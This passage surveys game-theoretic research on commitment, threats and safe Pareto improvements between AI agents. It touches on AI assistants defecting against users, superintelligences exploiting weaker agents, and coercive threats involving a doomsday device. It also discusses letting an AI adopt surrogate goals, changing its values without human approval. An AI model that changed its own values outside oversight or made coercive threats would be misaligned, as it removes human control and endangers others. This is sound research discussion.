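DiGiovanni thinks commitments to hurt anyone who refuses will probably be rare, because only an agent with unusually extreme values and little to lose would want to make one. But an agent can also cause harm by binding itself to something it would later regret. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, a real counterpart to the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated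 the Soviet leadership, and there would have been little chance to stop it once it was triggered.

They compare this with an automated US missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. Nobody was bargaining, but an automated system for carrying out threats could make a similar mistake. Letting a human intervene would reduce this risk but weaken the threat. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them to AI systems.

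### Holding out against a stronger agent

Updateless agents can also make demands, and in the third case a newcomer faces such a demand. If an incumbent playing Chicken expects newcomers to respond as well as they can to whatever it does, its best policy is to dare every time. The newcomer then yields, so the incumbent gets 5 and the newcomer gets 1.

Before meeting the updateless agent in power, a newcomer can use a commitment device to make itself unable to back down. Whether this helps the newcomer depends on how the incumbent treats opponents that can't back down.

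| Incumbent's policy toward a bound newcomer | Incumbent averages | Newcomer averages |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 1 | 5 |
| Yield 80% of the time | −0.2 | 3 |
| Yield 60% of the time | −1.4 | 1 |
| Always dare | −5 | −5 |

The newcomer gets 1 without the device, so it gains from using the device only if the incumbent yields more than 60 percent of the time. An incumbent that thinks it deserves 5 can therefore yield just under 60 percent of the time, and newcomers then have no reason to bind themselves. This is proportional refusal again, applied to an unequal standard. The rule deters anyone who asks for more than the refusing agent thinks they should get, however little that is.

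Devices may still help newcomers as a group if enough of them are bound before they meet an incumbent. Suppose a share d of newcomers arrive already bound, whatever incumbents do, and the rest will bind themselves if it pays. An incumbent that yields to bound newcomers just under 60 percent of the time averages about

5(1 − d) − 1.4d = 5 − 6.4d.

If the incumbent always yielded to bound newcomers, every newcomer would bind itself and the incumbent would get a payoff of 1. The tougher policy is therefore better for the incumbent as long as d, the share of newcomers that are bound, is below 62.5 percent. Above that, yielding is better. While the incumbent keeps to the tougher policy, two out of five of its meetings with bound newcomers end in conflict, and bound newcomers gain nothing on average.

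A newcomer has better prospects if it uses its device to refuse threats. Suppose the incumbent is the threatener in the threat game and the newcomer has 10 units. Paying would leave the newcomer with 4. If it binds itself to refuse, it keeps 10 if the incumbent learns of this in time to drop the threat, and ends up with 2 if not. With a probability g that the incumbent learns in time, refusing is worth

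10g + 2(1 − g) = 2 + 8g,

which is more than 4 when g is above 1/4. The device gives the newcomer the protection that an updateless agent already has.

The incumbent could respond by punishing every newcomer that binds itself to refuse. It would collect 6 units from each newcomer that paid and lose 1 for each that it punished, so punishing them would be profitable as long as more than one newcomer in seven still paid. Newcomers are therefore safest when nearly all of them can refuse and the incumbent knows it.

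### Agreements that neither side could trust

In the first three cases, devices at best moved units from one side to the other or prevented a loss. In the fourth, they create new value. Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer play Topper's prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 7 and mutual defection gives each 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1.

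The incumbent is willing to cooperate with anyone whose cooperation depends on its own. But the newcomer will defect whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent defects too and each gets 4. If each can bind itself to cooperate if the other does, each gets 7. Even a very powerful updateless agent gains 3 units from this device, because being updateless settles only its own conduct and doesn't assure it that the newcomer will cooperate. The newcomer may be unable to predict a more capable agent, so it too needs evidence that the other side will keep its commitment.

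In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues call a commitment device unilateral if one agent can use it alone, and multilateral if several agents must consent before it takes effect. A general who burns his own boats makes a unilateral commitment, while a legal contract is multilateral. Either kind of commitment can be conditional.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomer's commitment has to be conditional. If the newcomer bound itself to cooperate no matter what, the incumbent could get 10 by defecting. When the newcomer commits to cooperate only if the incumbent does, the incumbent gets 7 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional unilateral commitments are usually harder to build, because they bind an agent to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Several of them together can work like a contract. In the National Popular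 Vote Interstate Compact, for instance, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states promise the same.

### Programs that read each other

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining, and then to a 1971 book by Howard, who studied games in which only one player at a time could make its action depend on the other's. If both players say "I will cooperate if you do", the two statements alone don't determine what happens, because each player is waiting for the other.

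In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way around this, called program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that takes the other program's source code as input and chooses an action. A well-known example, which dates back to McAfee's work in 1984, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 7. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 4, so neither gains by switching.

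A causal decision theorist can use such a program too. DiGiovanni stresses that submitting it causes the other side's program to read it and respond, so the newcomer doesn't need to become updateless to take part.

Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space would turn cooperation into defection. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues described a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why two FairBots don't wait for each other forever. The reason is a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem:

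□(□P → P) → □P.

Here □ means "it is provable that", and P can be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperates itself, which makes P true. The programs' code is enough to prove this conditional. Löb's theorem then implies that P itself is provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

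Real programs are harder to check because, as Lin and colleagues point out, no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. Two agents might both be willing to cooperate and still fail to confirm that about each other.

### Why more possible agreements don't settle which one to choose

In 2010, Kalai and co-authors proved the commitment folk theorem. With suitable conditional commitments, players who meet only once can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure alone, though they may need a shared source of randomness to mix outcomes. The older folk theorem required repeated meetings so that players could punish each other later, whereas here the commitments themselves include the punishment.

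In Chicken, a driver can guarantee a payoff of 1 by yielding, and the two payoffs add up to at most 6. So conditional commitments can support any division of 6 that gives each driver at least 1. One such division is mutual yielding, which gives each driver 3 but is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game. It becomes stable if both drivers use a program that yields to its own copy and dares against everything else, since a driver who switched to another program would get at most 1.

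But the same construction can support 4.9 for one driver and 1.1 for the other. If the incumbent submits a program that requires this division and the newcomer submits one that requires the reverse, neither program meets the other's condition, so both carry out their punishment and the drivers crash. The theorem shows that each division is stable once both sides expect it, but not how they would come to expect the same one.

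Power may decide the outcome instead. If the incumbent publishes its program first and the newcomer responds to it, the newcomer's best response is to accept 1.1. Both sides are then better off than if they had crashed, but the incumbent gets nearly all the gain.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

Both sides may also have information they would rather not reveal. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended the folk theorem to such cases, using devices that disclose private information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. They gave conditions under which agents with these devices can reach outcomes that are efficient even given the information each side originally kept secret.

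To see what such a device could add, suppose an incumbent and a newcomer dispute 10 units. They can agree on a division or fight for all 10, but each loses 1 unit by fighting, whether it wins or not. A strong newcomer wins 60 percent of the time, so fighting is worth 5 units to it. A weak one wins 20 percent of the time, so fighting is worth 1. The incumbent considers the two types equally likely.

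Offering 5 would satisfy both types and leave the incumbent with 5. Offering 1 would satisfy only the weak type. The incumbent would keep 9 half the time and fight a strong newcomer the other half. A fight is worth 3 to the incumbent, so its average would be 6. It therefore offers 1, and half of all meetings end in a fight that destroys 2 units.

A strong newcomer could prevent the fight by proving its strength. But suppose the only proof is the design of its weapon, and an incumbent that has seen the design can defend against it well enough to win 80 percent of the time. Revealing the design would leave the newcomer as badly off as a weak one, so it keeps the design secret and fights.

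Now suppose the newcomer can use a device that shows the design only to a program already bound to give strong newcomers 6 units. The incumbent gets 4 instead of the 3 it expects from fighting, and the newcomer gets 6 instead of 5. Any division that gives the newcomer between 5 and 7 leaves neither side worse off than fighting, so they still have to agree on one. If the newcomer insists on getting 7 and the incumbent insists on giving only 5, they fight.

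### When it hurts to simulate the other side

An agent might also check another agent's intentions by running a copy of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses what happens when only one side can do this and has to pay for it. In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. In every equilibrium without simulation, Bobble is likely to defect, so Alice declines and neither gains anything.

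Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. A second equilibrium appears, in which the assistant defects 7 percent of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. If she trusts it blindly, she gains

0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250

on average. Simulating gives her the same amount, because she avoids being robbed but pays the fee. Bobble averages $25,000 whether its assistant cooperates or defects. If the fee fell to $1,000, Alice would still check five times in six, but the assistant would defect only 1 percent of the time.

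Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation makes both sides better off in a broad class of trust games like this one. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In some other games, only the simulated side benefits, as in the following example, where the simulator chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
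| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better by choosing Left, so the simulator chooses Down and gets 2. If the simulator is sure to simulate and respond as well as it can, the other player chooses Right instead. The simulator's best response is then Up, which gives it 1 and the other player 2, because simulating the other player has let that player move first. An incumbent that simulates newcomers to predict them could lose its advantage in this way if it simply made its best response.

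Simulation can even make both sides worse off if they could cooperate only because the simulated player could keep something private. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that these results assume the simulator always makes a best response to what it learns. An updateless incumbent would not have to do this, so it might avoid the loss in the example above.

The reverse case, in which a weak agent simulates a powerful one, is closer to that of a newcomer unsure whether to trust an incumbent. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator that can learn how likely the other side is to take each action, but not which action it will take on a particular occasion. This small change removes the benefit of simulation in the simplest trust games. Once Alice has paid the $7,000 fee to check, she will trust any assistant that defects less than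 20 percent of the time, since at 20 percent her average gain is zero. Bobble therefore does best to set the defection rate just below 20 percent. Checking would then gain Alice almost nothing, so she doesn't pay for it.

The paper generalises this to opponents that see the simulator's choice before responding and can plan a response to each one. Such an opponent can respond so harshly to every choice except the one it wants that the simulator ends up with no more than it could have secured alone. The simulator then has no reason to give up any payoff for a simulation, and by the theorem, simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both. An incumbent that can predict newcomers and choose its policy in advance has much the same power. In Chicken, its policy of always daring leaves the newcomer with 1, and the newcomer wouldn't give up any of that to confirm the policy.

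### Agents that learn to commit

Most of this theory assumes that someone has already written the right program. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-interested agents could learn to use a multilateral commitment device. The agents learned by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour toward whatever brought higher rewards. At each step, every agent proposed an action for itself, then saw all the proposals and decided whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone committed, the environment made them carry it out. Otherwise, each agent chose its action freely.

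Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this process in the prisoner's dilemma, and that it is better for both players than mutual defection. Their training method also let each agent account for how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit. In experiments on several social dilemmas, agents trained this way earned more than agents that learned independently, agents that could pay each other to cooperate, and agents that could follow a mediator's advice.

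This device works only if everyone consents, so an agent can't use it to lock itself into a threat that the other side rejects. For the same reason, it can't help a newcomer against an incumbent that prefers no deal. In Chicken, two drivers who would otherwise average 2.5 each should both commit to yielding, which gives them 3 each. But an incumbent that expects to get 5 because the newcomer always yields will decline.

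Most learning agents store their behaviour in neural network weights, which other agents can't readily interpret. Lin and colleagues instead had a language model write each agent's policy as an ordinary program, so that agents could respond to each other's code. The model read the opponent's program, wrote a response, and revised it using scores from trial games and tests of whether the code ran correctly. The method solved several simple coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a task in which agents have to coordinate their movements on a grid. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) with first showing that language models could interpret programs in this way.

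These tasks reward coordination, so they reveal little about how such agents would handle threats. The method may even make agents vulnerable to threats, because it trains the model to write a best response to whatever program it reads, and the best response to a fixed demand is to give in.

### Would the powerful exploit everyone else?

Hammond and colleagues call credible commitment "dual-use" because the same ability supports both promises and threats, which can be hard to separate. For example, ransomware is more profitable if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment. They therefore recommend studying where and how AI agents should be able to commit. They also suggest building trust by other means, such as identifiers that let agents earn a reputation. An agent could still earn a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the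 losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards.

Dafoe and colleagues are fairly optimistic about skills that help agents cooperate, even if those skills also help them coerce. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They consider this most plausible for coercion that only transfers wealth, though they think deterrence often limits destructive coercion too. The argument applies poorly to commitment devices. In the simplified version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, giving both sides a device that works 90 percent of the time reduces what each side gets on average from 5 units to 0.95. Incumbents and newcomers are also unlikely to gain equally from such devices.

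A more promising suggestion from Dafoe and colleagues is that multilateral devices may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. Requiring both sides' consent would have stopped the newcomer from binding itself to a threat that the incumbent was going to refuse, and it still allows the agreement in the prisoner's dilemma. But an incumbent could tell a newcomer to sign a contract giving up 6 units or else lose 8, and the newcomer would sign. If only multilateral devices were available, newcomers could not bind themselves to refuse.

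How much this matters depends on what powerful agents would want from weaker ones. Dai can imagine a top tier of superintelligences, built by especially clever, wise or lucky civilisations, that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else they can. Kokotajlo partly agrees, but compares this to the most capable people forming an elite that rules the rest, which he thinks is typically not that bad. Governments keep kidnapping rare, but they also make a milder threat themselves, to jail people who don't pay their taxes. Kokotajlo adds that exploitation would be much less severe if the average agent were more capable, and that a bully might provoke the others into uniting against it before it could act.

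On this view, powerful agents would stop most newcomers' threats and keep their own demands moderate. Dai doubts that their demands would be moderate, because a superintelligence might not need its victims alive and obedient, as human exploiters do.

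## Can bargainers limit the damage without agreeing on what is fair?

Two bargainers who disagree about what is fair may still agree that a clash is bad for both of them. They can then use a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, in which both sides make the same demands as before but replace the result of a clash with a less harmful one. The change is "safe" because it leaves nobody worse off, however the bargaining would have gone.

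Suppose the drivers in Chicken can hold their contest in a driving simulator and will honour the result. If one dares and the other yields, they still get 5 and 1. If both yield, they still get 3 each. If the simulated cars crash, each driver pays a forfeit and ends up with −1 instead of −5. But both drivers must choose as if a crash still gave them −5.

In the mixed equilibrium, the agents still crash one time in 16, but each now averages 2.75 instead of 2.5. The gain is larger for agents that are more likely to crash. For example, if two updateless agents both dare because each expects the other to yield, they now get −1 each instead of −5. Neither has to change its prior or accept that 3 each is fair.

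### What if cheap crashes make drivers bolder?

In the simulator, a driver who goes by the real payoffs has more reason to dare than in ordinary Chicken. If the other driver yields with probability y, daring is worth 5y − (1 − y) = 6y − 1 and yielding is worth 2y + 1, so daring is better when y is above 1/2. In ordinary Chicken, y has to be above 3/4.

| | Crash rate | First driver averages | Second driver averages |
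|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Chicken | 1 in 16 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Simulator, both choose as if a crash gave −5 | 1 in 16 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Simulator, only the second driver goes by the real payoffs | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Simulator, both go by the real payoffs | 1 in 4 | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, the second driver always dares, because the first still yields three times out of four. The first driver would have been much better off refusing to use the simulator. In the last row, crashes are less harmful but four times as common, and both drivers do worse than in ordinary Chicken. So an SPI needs some way to keep each side's demands unchanged.

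### Telling delegates to fear a harmless clash

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send its army to demand the desert or keep the army at home for defence. If both demand it, they fight and get −3 each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

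The countries could also send their leaders without armies. If both leaders demand the desert, they don't start a war, and each country gets 1. But if only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so each country is better off with an army, whatever the other does.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain well. The parliaments don't know how the commissions will choose, and may not be able to estimate how likely war is. They can still publicly instruct the commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, because otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

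The commissions now face a game with the same payoffs as the armed one, so they should play it the same way. Where war would have broken out, both leaders now demand the desert and each country gets 1. Every other outcome is unchanged. In the mixed equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in 16, so the instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

This argument makes two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect their choices. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the first assumption becomes implausible if the delegates can make further commitments of their own.

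Sometimes only one side needs a commitment device. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first will steal from it if it can, so the second guards it, which slows both robots down. The first robot's owner can instruct it never to steal, and to choose between projects as if the second were still guarding the resource. The second then has no reason to guard. If both robots work on the first project, the owners get 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4, and they also gain in every other case.

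Oesterheld has since pointed out a gap in the justification for SPIs. An arrangement may be better for everyone than the default but worse for one side than another option that side has. For example, Aliceland might prefer to bind itself to sending its army if it expected Bobbesia to give way. One possible answer is to look for a change that improves on whatever strategies the agents would otherwise use, without treating any of them as the default.

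### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposed that an agent could also limit the damage from threats by giving its successor a surrogate goal, which matters to the successor but not to the original agent. The hope is that threateners will target this goal instead of what the original agent cares about.

In the threat game, the threatener loses 1 unit if it punishes the target, and the target loses 8. Suppose the target builds a successor that hates the burning of a certain paper token as much as losing 8 units. The successor is then as likely to pay to save the token as to avoid the real punishment. If the threatener would lose only 0.9 units by burning the token, it will threaten to do that instead.

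If the successor gives in half the time, the threatener averages 2.55 units instead of 2.5. The average outcome by the original target's values rises from 3 to 7, because a failed threat now destroys only a piece of paper. The target still loses 6 units whenever its successor gives in, so a surrogate goal doesn't help a target that always gives in.

Because punishing now hurts the threatener slightly less, threats also become slightly more attractive. Threatening is now profitable until the chance of refusal exceeds 87 percent, up from 86 percent. The target could make punishing almost as bad for the threatener as before, but the threatener may want some compensation for the risk that the successor doesn't really care about the token.

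The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, notes that the agent can keep its values and only has to respond to a threat against the surrogate as it would to an equally credible threat against what it really cares about. But the threatener must be able to verify that the agent will respond this way, since it would have no leverage over an agent that ignored threats to the surrogate.

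### Renegotiation

The other main way to build an SPI is for each agent to submit a program that renegotiates after a clash. Each program first checks whether the other renegotiates too. If so, it works out what their default programs would do against each other. If the result is wasteful, both programs propose a replacement that is at least as good for both sides, and they carry it out if the proposals match. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

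The Center's example is a dispute between agents A and B over what values to give a powerful successor. A demands a 50 percent share for its values. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130 percent, so the device goes off by default. If both use renegotiation programs, they still make these demands but can replace this outcome with one in which each tries to take over without the device. They could also simulate the struggle and honour the result, as two countries might replace a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as it would have in the war.

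This doesn't tell the agents which replacement to choose. A might prefer a lottery while B prefers a contest of strength. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it can bring back the disagreement that the SPI was meant to avoid.

### When does each agent have its own reason to join?

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves this problem. It allows agents to have different and even mistaken beliefs about each other, as updateless agents with different priors might.

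In their main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both employers get nothing. Each assistant expects the other to give way, so each insists on its employer's favourite slot and there is no meeting.

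An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other. The first two slots are efficient and the third isn't, so the least either employer gets in an efficient outcome is 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each agent does at least as well in expectation by being willing to renegotiate to an outcome that gives it this minimum. If both are willing, both get at least 1.

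Each program announces a set of replacements that it would accept, instead of proposing a single one. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. An agent can therefore accept a modest replacement and still hope for a better one. The set can also depend on the other program, so that an agent offers the modest replacement only when it would otherwise do worse.

The first assistant can safely accept replacements that give the second employer no more than 1. The second employer could have got 1 by giving way completely, so such an offer doesn't reward it for insisting on more. The second assistant can reason the same way, so both can safely accept an outcome that gives each employer 1. In Chicken, the least a driver gets in an efficient outcome is also 1. Two drivers who both dare would therefore get at least 1 each instead of −5, without agreeing on who should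 have yielded.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that agents with conflicting interests can fail to get more than these guaranteed minimum payoffs, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The programs can read each other exactly, and the agents submit them at the same time.
- Each agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the programs find no replacement, the other side must treat a renegotiating program just as it would have treated the default.
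- Each agent is also certain that offering the modest replacements won't lead the other side to withdraw better ones.
- If two programs have the same expected payoff, agents choose the one that is more open to renegotiation.

Much depends on the assumptions about punishment. The Center defends them by arguing that if an agent offers a fallback only to those who don't bargain harder against it, anyone who bargains harder would lose the fallback. But others might overlook this condition and demand more from any agent that uses SPIs. The Center also acknowledges that the 2024 algorithm makes its offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the Center had not yet confirmed it formally.

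The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that letting bargainers read each other's exact code can make aggressive commitments more credible, as well as cooperative ones.

### Friendly and Clippy

Even if a safe Pareto improvement would benefit both sides, one may refuse to join because it expects the other to bargain more aggressively. DiGiovanni illustrates this with Yudkowsky's procedure, in which a side whose offer is rejected replies with a new one that is worse for itself and very slightly worse for the side that refused. If both keep doing this, they eventually reach a deal that wastes something but is better than a fight. Neither gains by starting with a larger demand.

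Suppose Friendly, an AI system with human-friendly goals, proposes this procedure to Clippy, an AI system with very different goals. Clippy declines because it thinks that Friendly will probably back down without the procedure, and that Friendly will demand more once Friendly knows they can avoid the worst outcome.

In the simulator version of Chicken, a small drop in Friendly's chance of yielding is enough to deter Clippy from joining. Suppose Clippy expects Friendly to yield 90 percent of the time in ordinary Chicken, so that daring is worth 4. In the simulator, daring would be worth 4.4 if Friendly were still as likely to yield, but only 3.2 if that chance fell to 70 percent. Clippy gains from joining only if Friendly will yield there more than five times out of six.

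Friendly can promise not to demand more if Clippy joins than if it doesn't. To make this credible, Friendly has to show how it would have bargained in the case that didn't happen, because Clippy sees only the demand Friendly actually makes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs built from commitments that others can verify afterwards, but Clippy can't verify this promise just by watching what Friendly does.

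The promise has two versions. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand as it would if its counterpart refused to join. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as it would if it had known of the refusal before setting its demand. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart joins, but chose that figure because it expected the counterpart to join. If it had known the counterpart would refuse, it would have demanded 50 percent. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

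The second condition also protects an agent whose opponents don't use SPIs. In the example, such an opponent would face a demand for 60 percent instead of 50, which makes a real clash more likely. The Center hasn't decided whether an SPI needs this stronger condition.

### What could rule out SPIs too early?

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026), the Center says it expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default. But it worries that people or early AI systems might make this impossible by mistake.

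As a precaution, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This rule could prevent the system from implementing a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) such as adopting a surrogate goal. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve the change. Developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

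An agent that sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may make them too high, because it knows that threats will soon target only the surrogate. Others can foresee this, see no reason to cooperate, and refuse. If the agent adopts the surrogate goal first, the successor that sets its demands will care about the threats they provoke. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

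The Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments that rule out SPIs, and whether they suggest SPIs where these would clearly help. It will also check whether models misunderstand what an SPI is, are overconfident about unsettled questions, or fail to look for alternatives before a high-stakes decision. The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The Center also wants to see whether just giving models reading material on SPIs improves their behaviour.

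The Center is cautious about using the results because training a model to avoid ruling out SPIs might make it put off commitments for too long, including ones that would support an SPI. It therefore intends to concentrate on clear mistakes instead of changing how models bargain in general. It expects such mistakes in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well findings from current models will apply to later ones.

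### Selling the risk of a crash

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that many games have no SPI. The countries in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example could send their leaders without armies, but drivers in ordinary Chicken have no such spare option. Most of the earlier methods therefore don't work for Chicken unless someone adds an option like the simulator.

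Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players first play a "token game", for example by writing "dare" or "yield" on slips of paper and revealing them together. Before playing it, the players commit to what they will do, and what they will pay each other, after each result. If the token game has the same structure as the real game, and each of its results is better for both sides than the matching result of the real game, the token game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

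Payments between the drivers aren't enough in Chicken, because every outcome except a crash already gives them the highest possible total of 6. But they can bring in an outside investor. The drivers commit to yield instead of crashing if both slips say "dare", which gives them 6 units between them, and then to pay the investor 16. This leaves each with −5, the same as if they had crashed. An investor who thinks this will happen one time in 16 should be willing to pay up to 1 unit for the contract.

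The drivers split this unit, so each gains 0.5 whatever is written on the slips. Their average rises from 2.5 to 3, which is what they would have got by always yielding. They have no reason to become bolder, since clashing is still 6 units worse for each than yielding to a driver who dares. Unlike the drivers, the investor is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

The scheme also requires the drivers to make no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The investor must have no influence on what the drivers do. The drivers also shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, since they could infer from it how likely the investor thinks a clash is.

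Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and found that SPIs were much more common and more valuable when the players could pay each other. Payments also tended to make the SPI selection problem harder, because they give players more ways to divide the gain.

### Delaying commitments

SPIs reduce the damage from a clash. Another approach gives agents time to discover that their commitments conflict before the commitments become binding. The Center gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

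Either system could say it will withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an opponent that sees this has a reason to demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional demand. A protocol called Boomerang tries to solve this by making every commitment revocable for the same fixed time. The name comes from a version of Chicken in which a steering wheel thrown out of the car comes back and the driver has one chance to catch it.

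All parties make their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each commitment arrives. Before the fixed time runs out, each party sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The parties open these decisions afterwards. A party may let its decision depend on another's only if its own commitment becomes binding later than the other's.

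In the protocol's example, each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who dares successfully gains 10, and one who yields loses 20. Drivers can revoke their commitments for one minute.

1. One second into the contest, Alice commits to dare. Bob hasn't seen this, and makes the same commitment a second later.
2. Both commitments are now public, so both drivers know that they conflict and that Alice was first.
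3. At 53 seconds, Bob seals a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice seals a decision to keep hers.
4. After the minute is up, they open their decisions. Alice's commitment becomes binding and Bob's lapses, so he yields.

The drivers can still improve on this. Suppose Bob realises they could both stop, and he could publicly admit that Alice is braver and pay her 1 unit. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose only 1 instead of 20. But Alice won't withdraw first without a guarantee. A further rule lets Bob post his offer as a new commitment and allow Alice's earlier decision to depend on it. Alice can reject this permission.

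Each step could start a new race, so the protocol has further rules to prevent this.

| New race | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Ending the revocable period early, to be bound first | The period has a fixed length that nobody can shorten |
| Convincing others that you won't withdraw | Anyone who learns your decision early can cancel your commitment |
| Sealing a decision at once, as a sign of resolve | Nobody can seal a decision until some time has passed |
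| Holding out for a better last-minute offer | New offers must arrive well before the deadline |

Bargainers still race to commit first at the very beginning, because whoever does gets the better deal. The protocol makes losing this race less dangerous, provided that the loser withdraws. Bob might keep his commitment anyway, either to build a reputation for ruthlessness or because he rejects "first come, first served" as a standard and thinks that being a second faster doesn't entitle Alice to more. If he used proportional refusal, he would keep it just often enough that Alice gained nothing from committing first, so some of these conflicts would still end in a crash.

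An agent could also evade the rules by hiring a reliable intermediary. It would announce its decision publicly and have the intermediary seal and submit that decision. Nobody else would have the proof needed to cancel the commitment, but others would believe the announcement if they trusted the intermediary. The protocol has no settled way to prevent this.

### What must be in place before they meet?

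None of these approaches requires the parties to share a standard of fairness, but all of them take preparation. If both sides take part in an SPI, they need a less harmful outcome to replace the clash, a way to make their commitments depend on each other, and evidence that joining won't change their demands. If they use renegotiation programs, they must also be able to read each other's code and have a common rule for choosing among acceptable replacements. An agent can adopt a surrogate goal alone, but it has to do so before it sets its demands, and potential threateners have to know about the goal and believe the agent has adopted it.

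Boomerang depends less on how each agent reasons and more on the institutions around it. Nearly everyone has to use the same system, and binding commitments have to be hard to make elsewhere. Otherwise, an agent could commit outside the system. Users might penalise agents that do this, but each would prefer to leave the burden of punishing to the others. Agents are also more likely to accept the protocol before they know who will be fastest or strongest, since an agent that already has an advantage in making commitments would have little reason to give it up.
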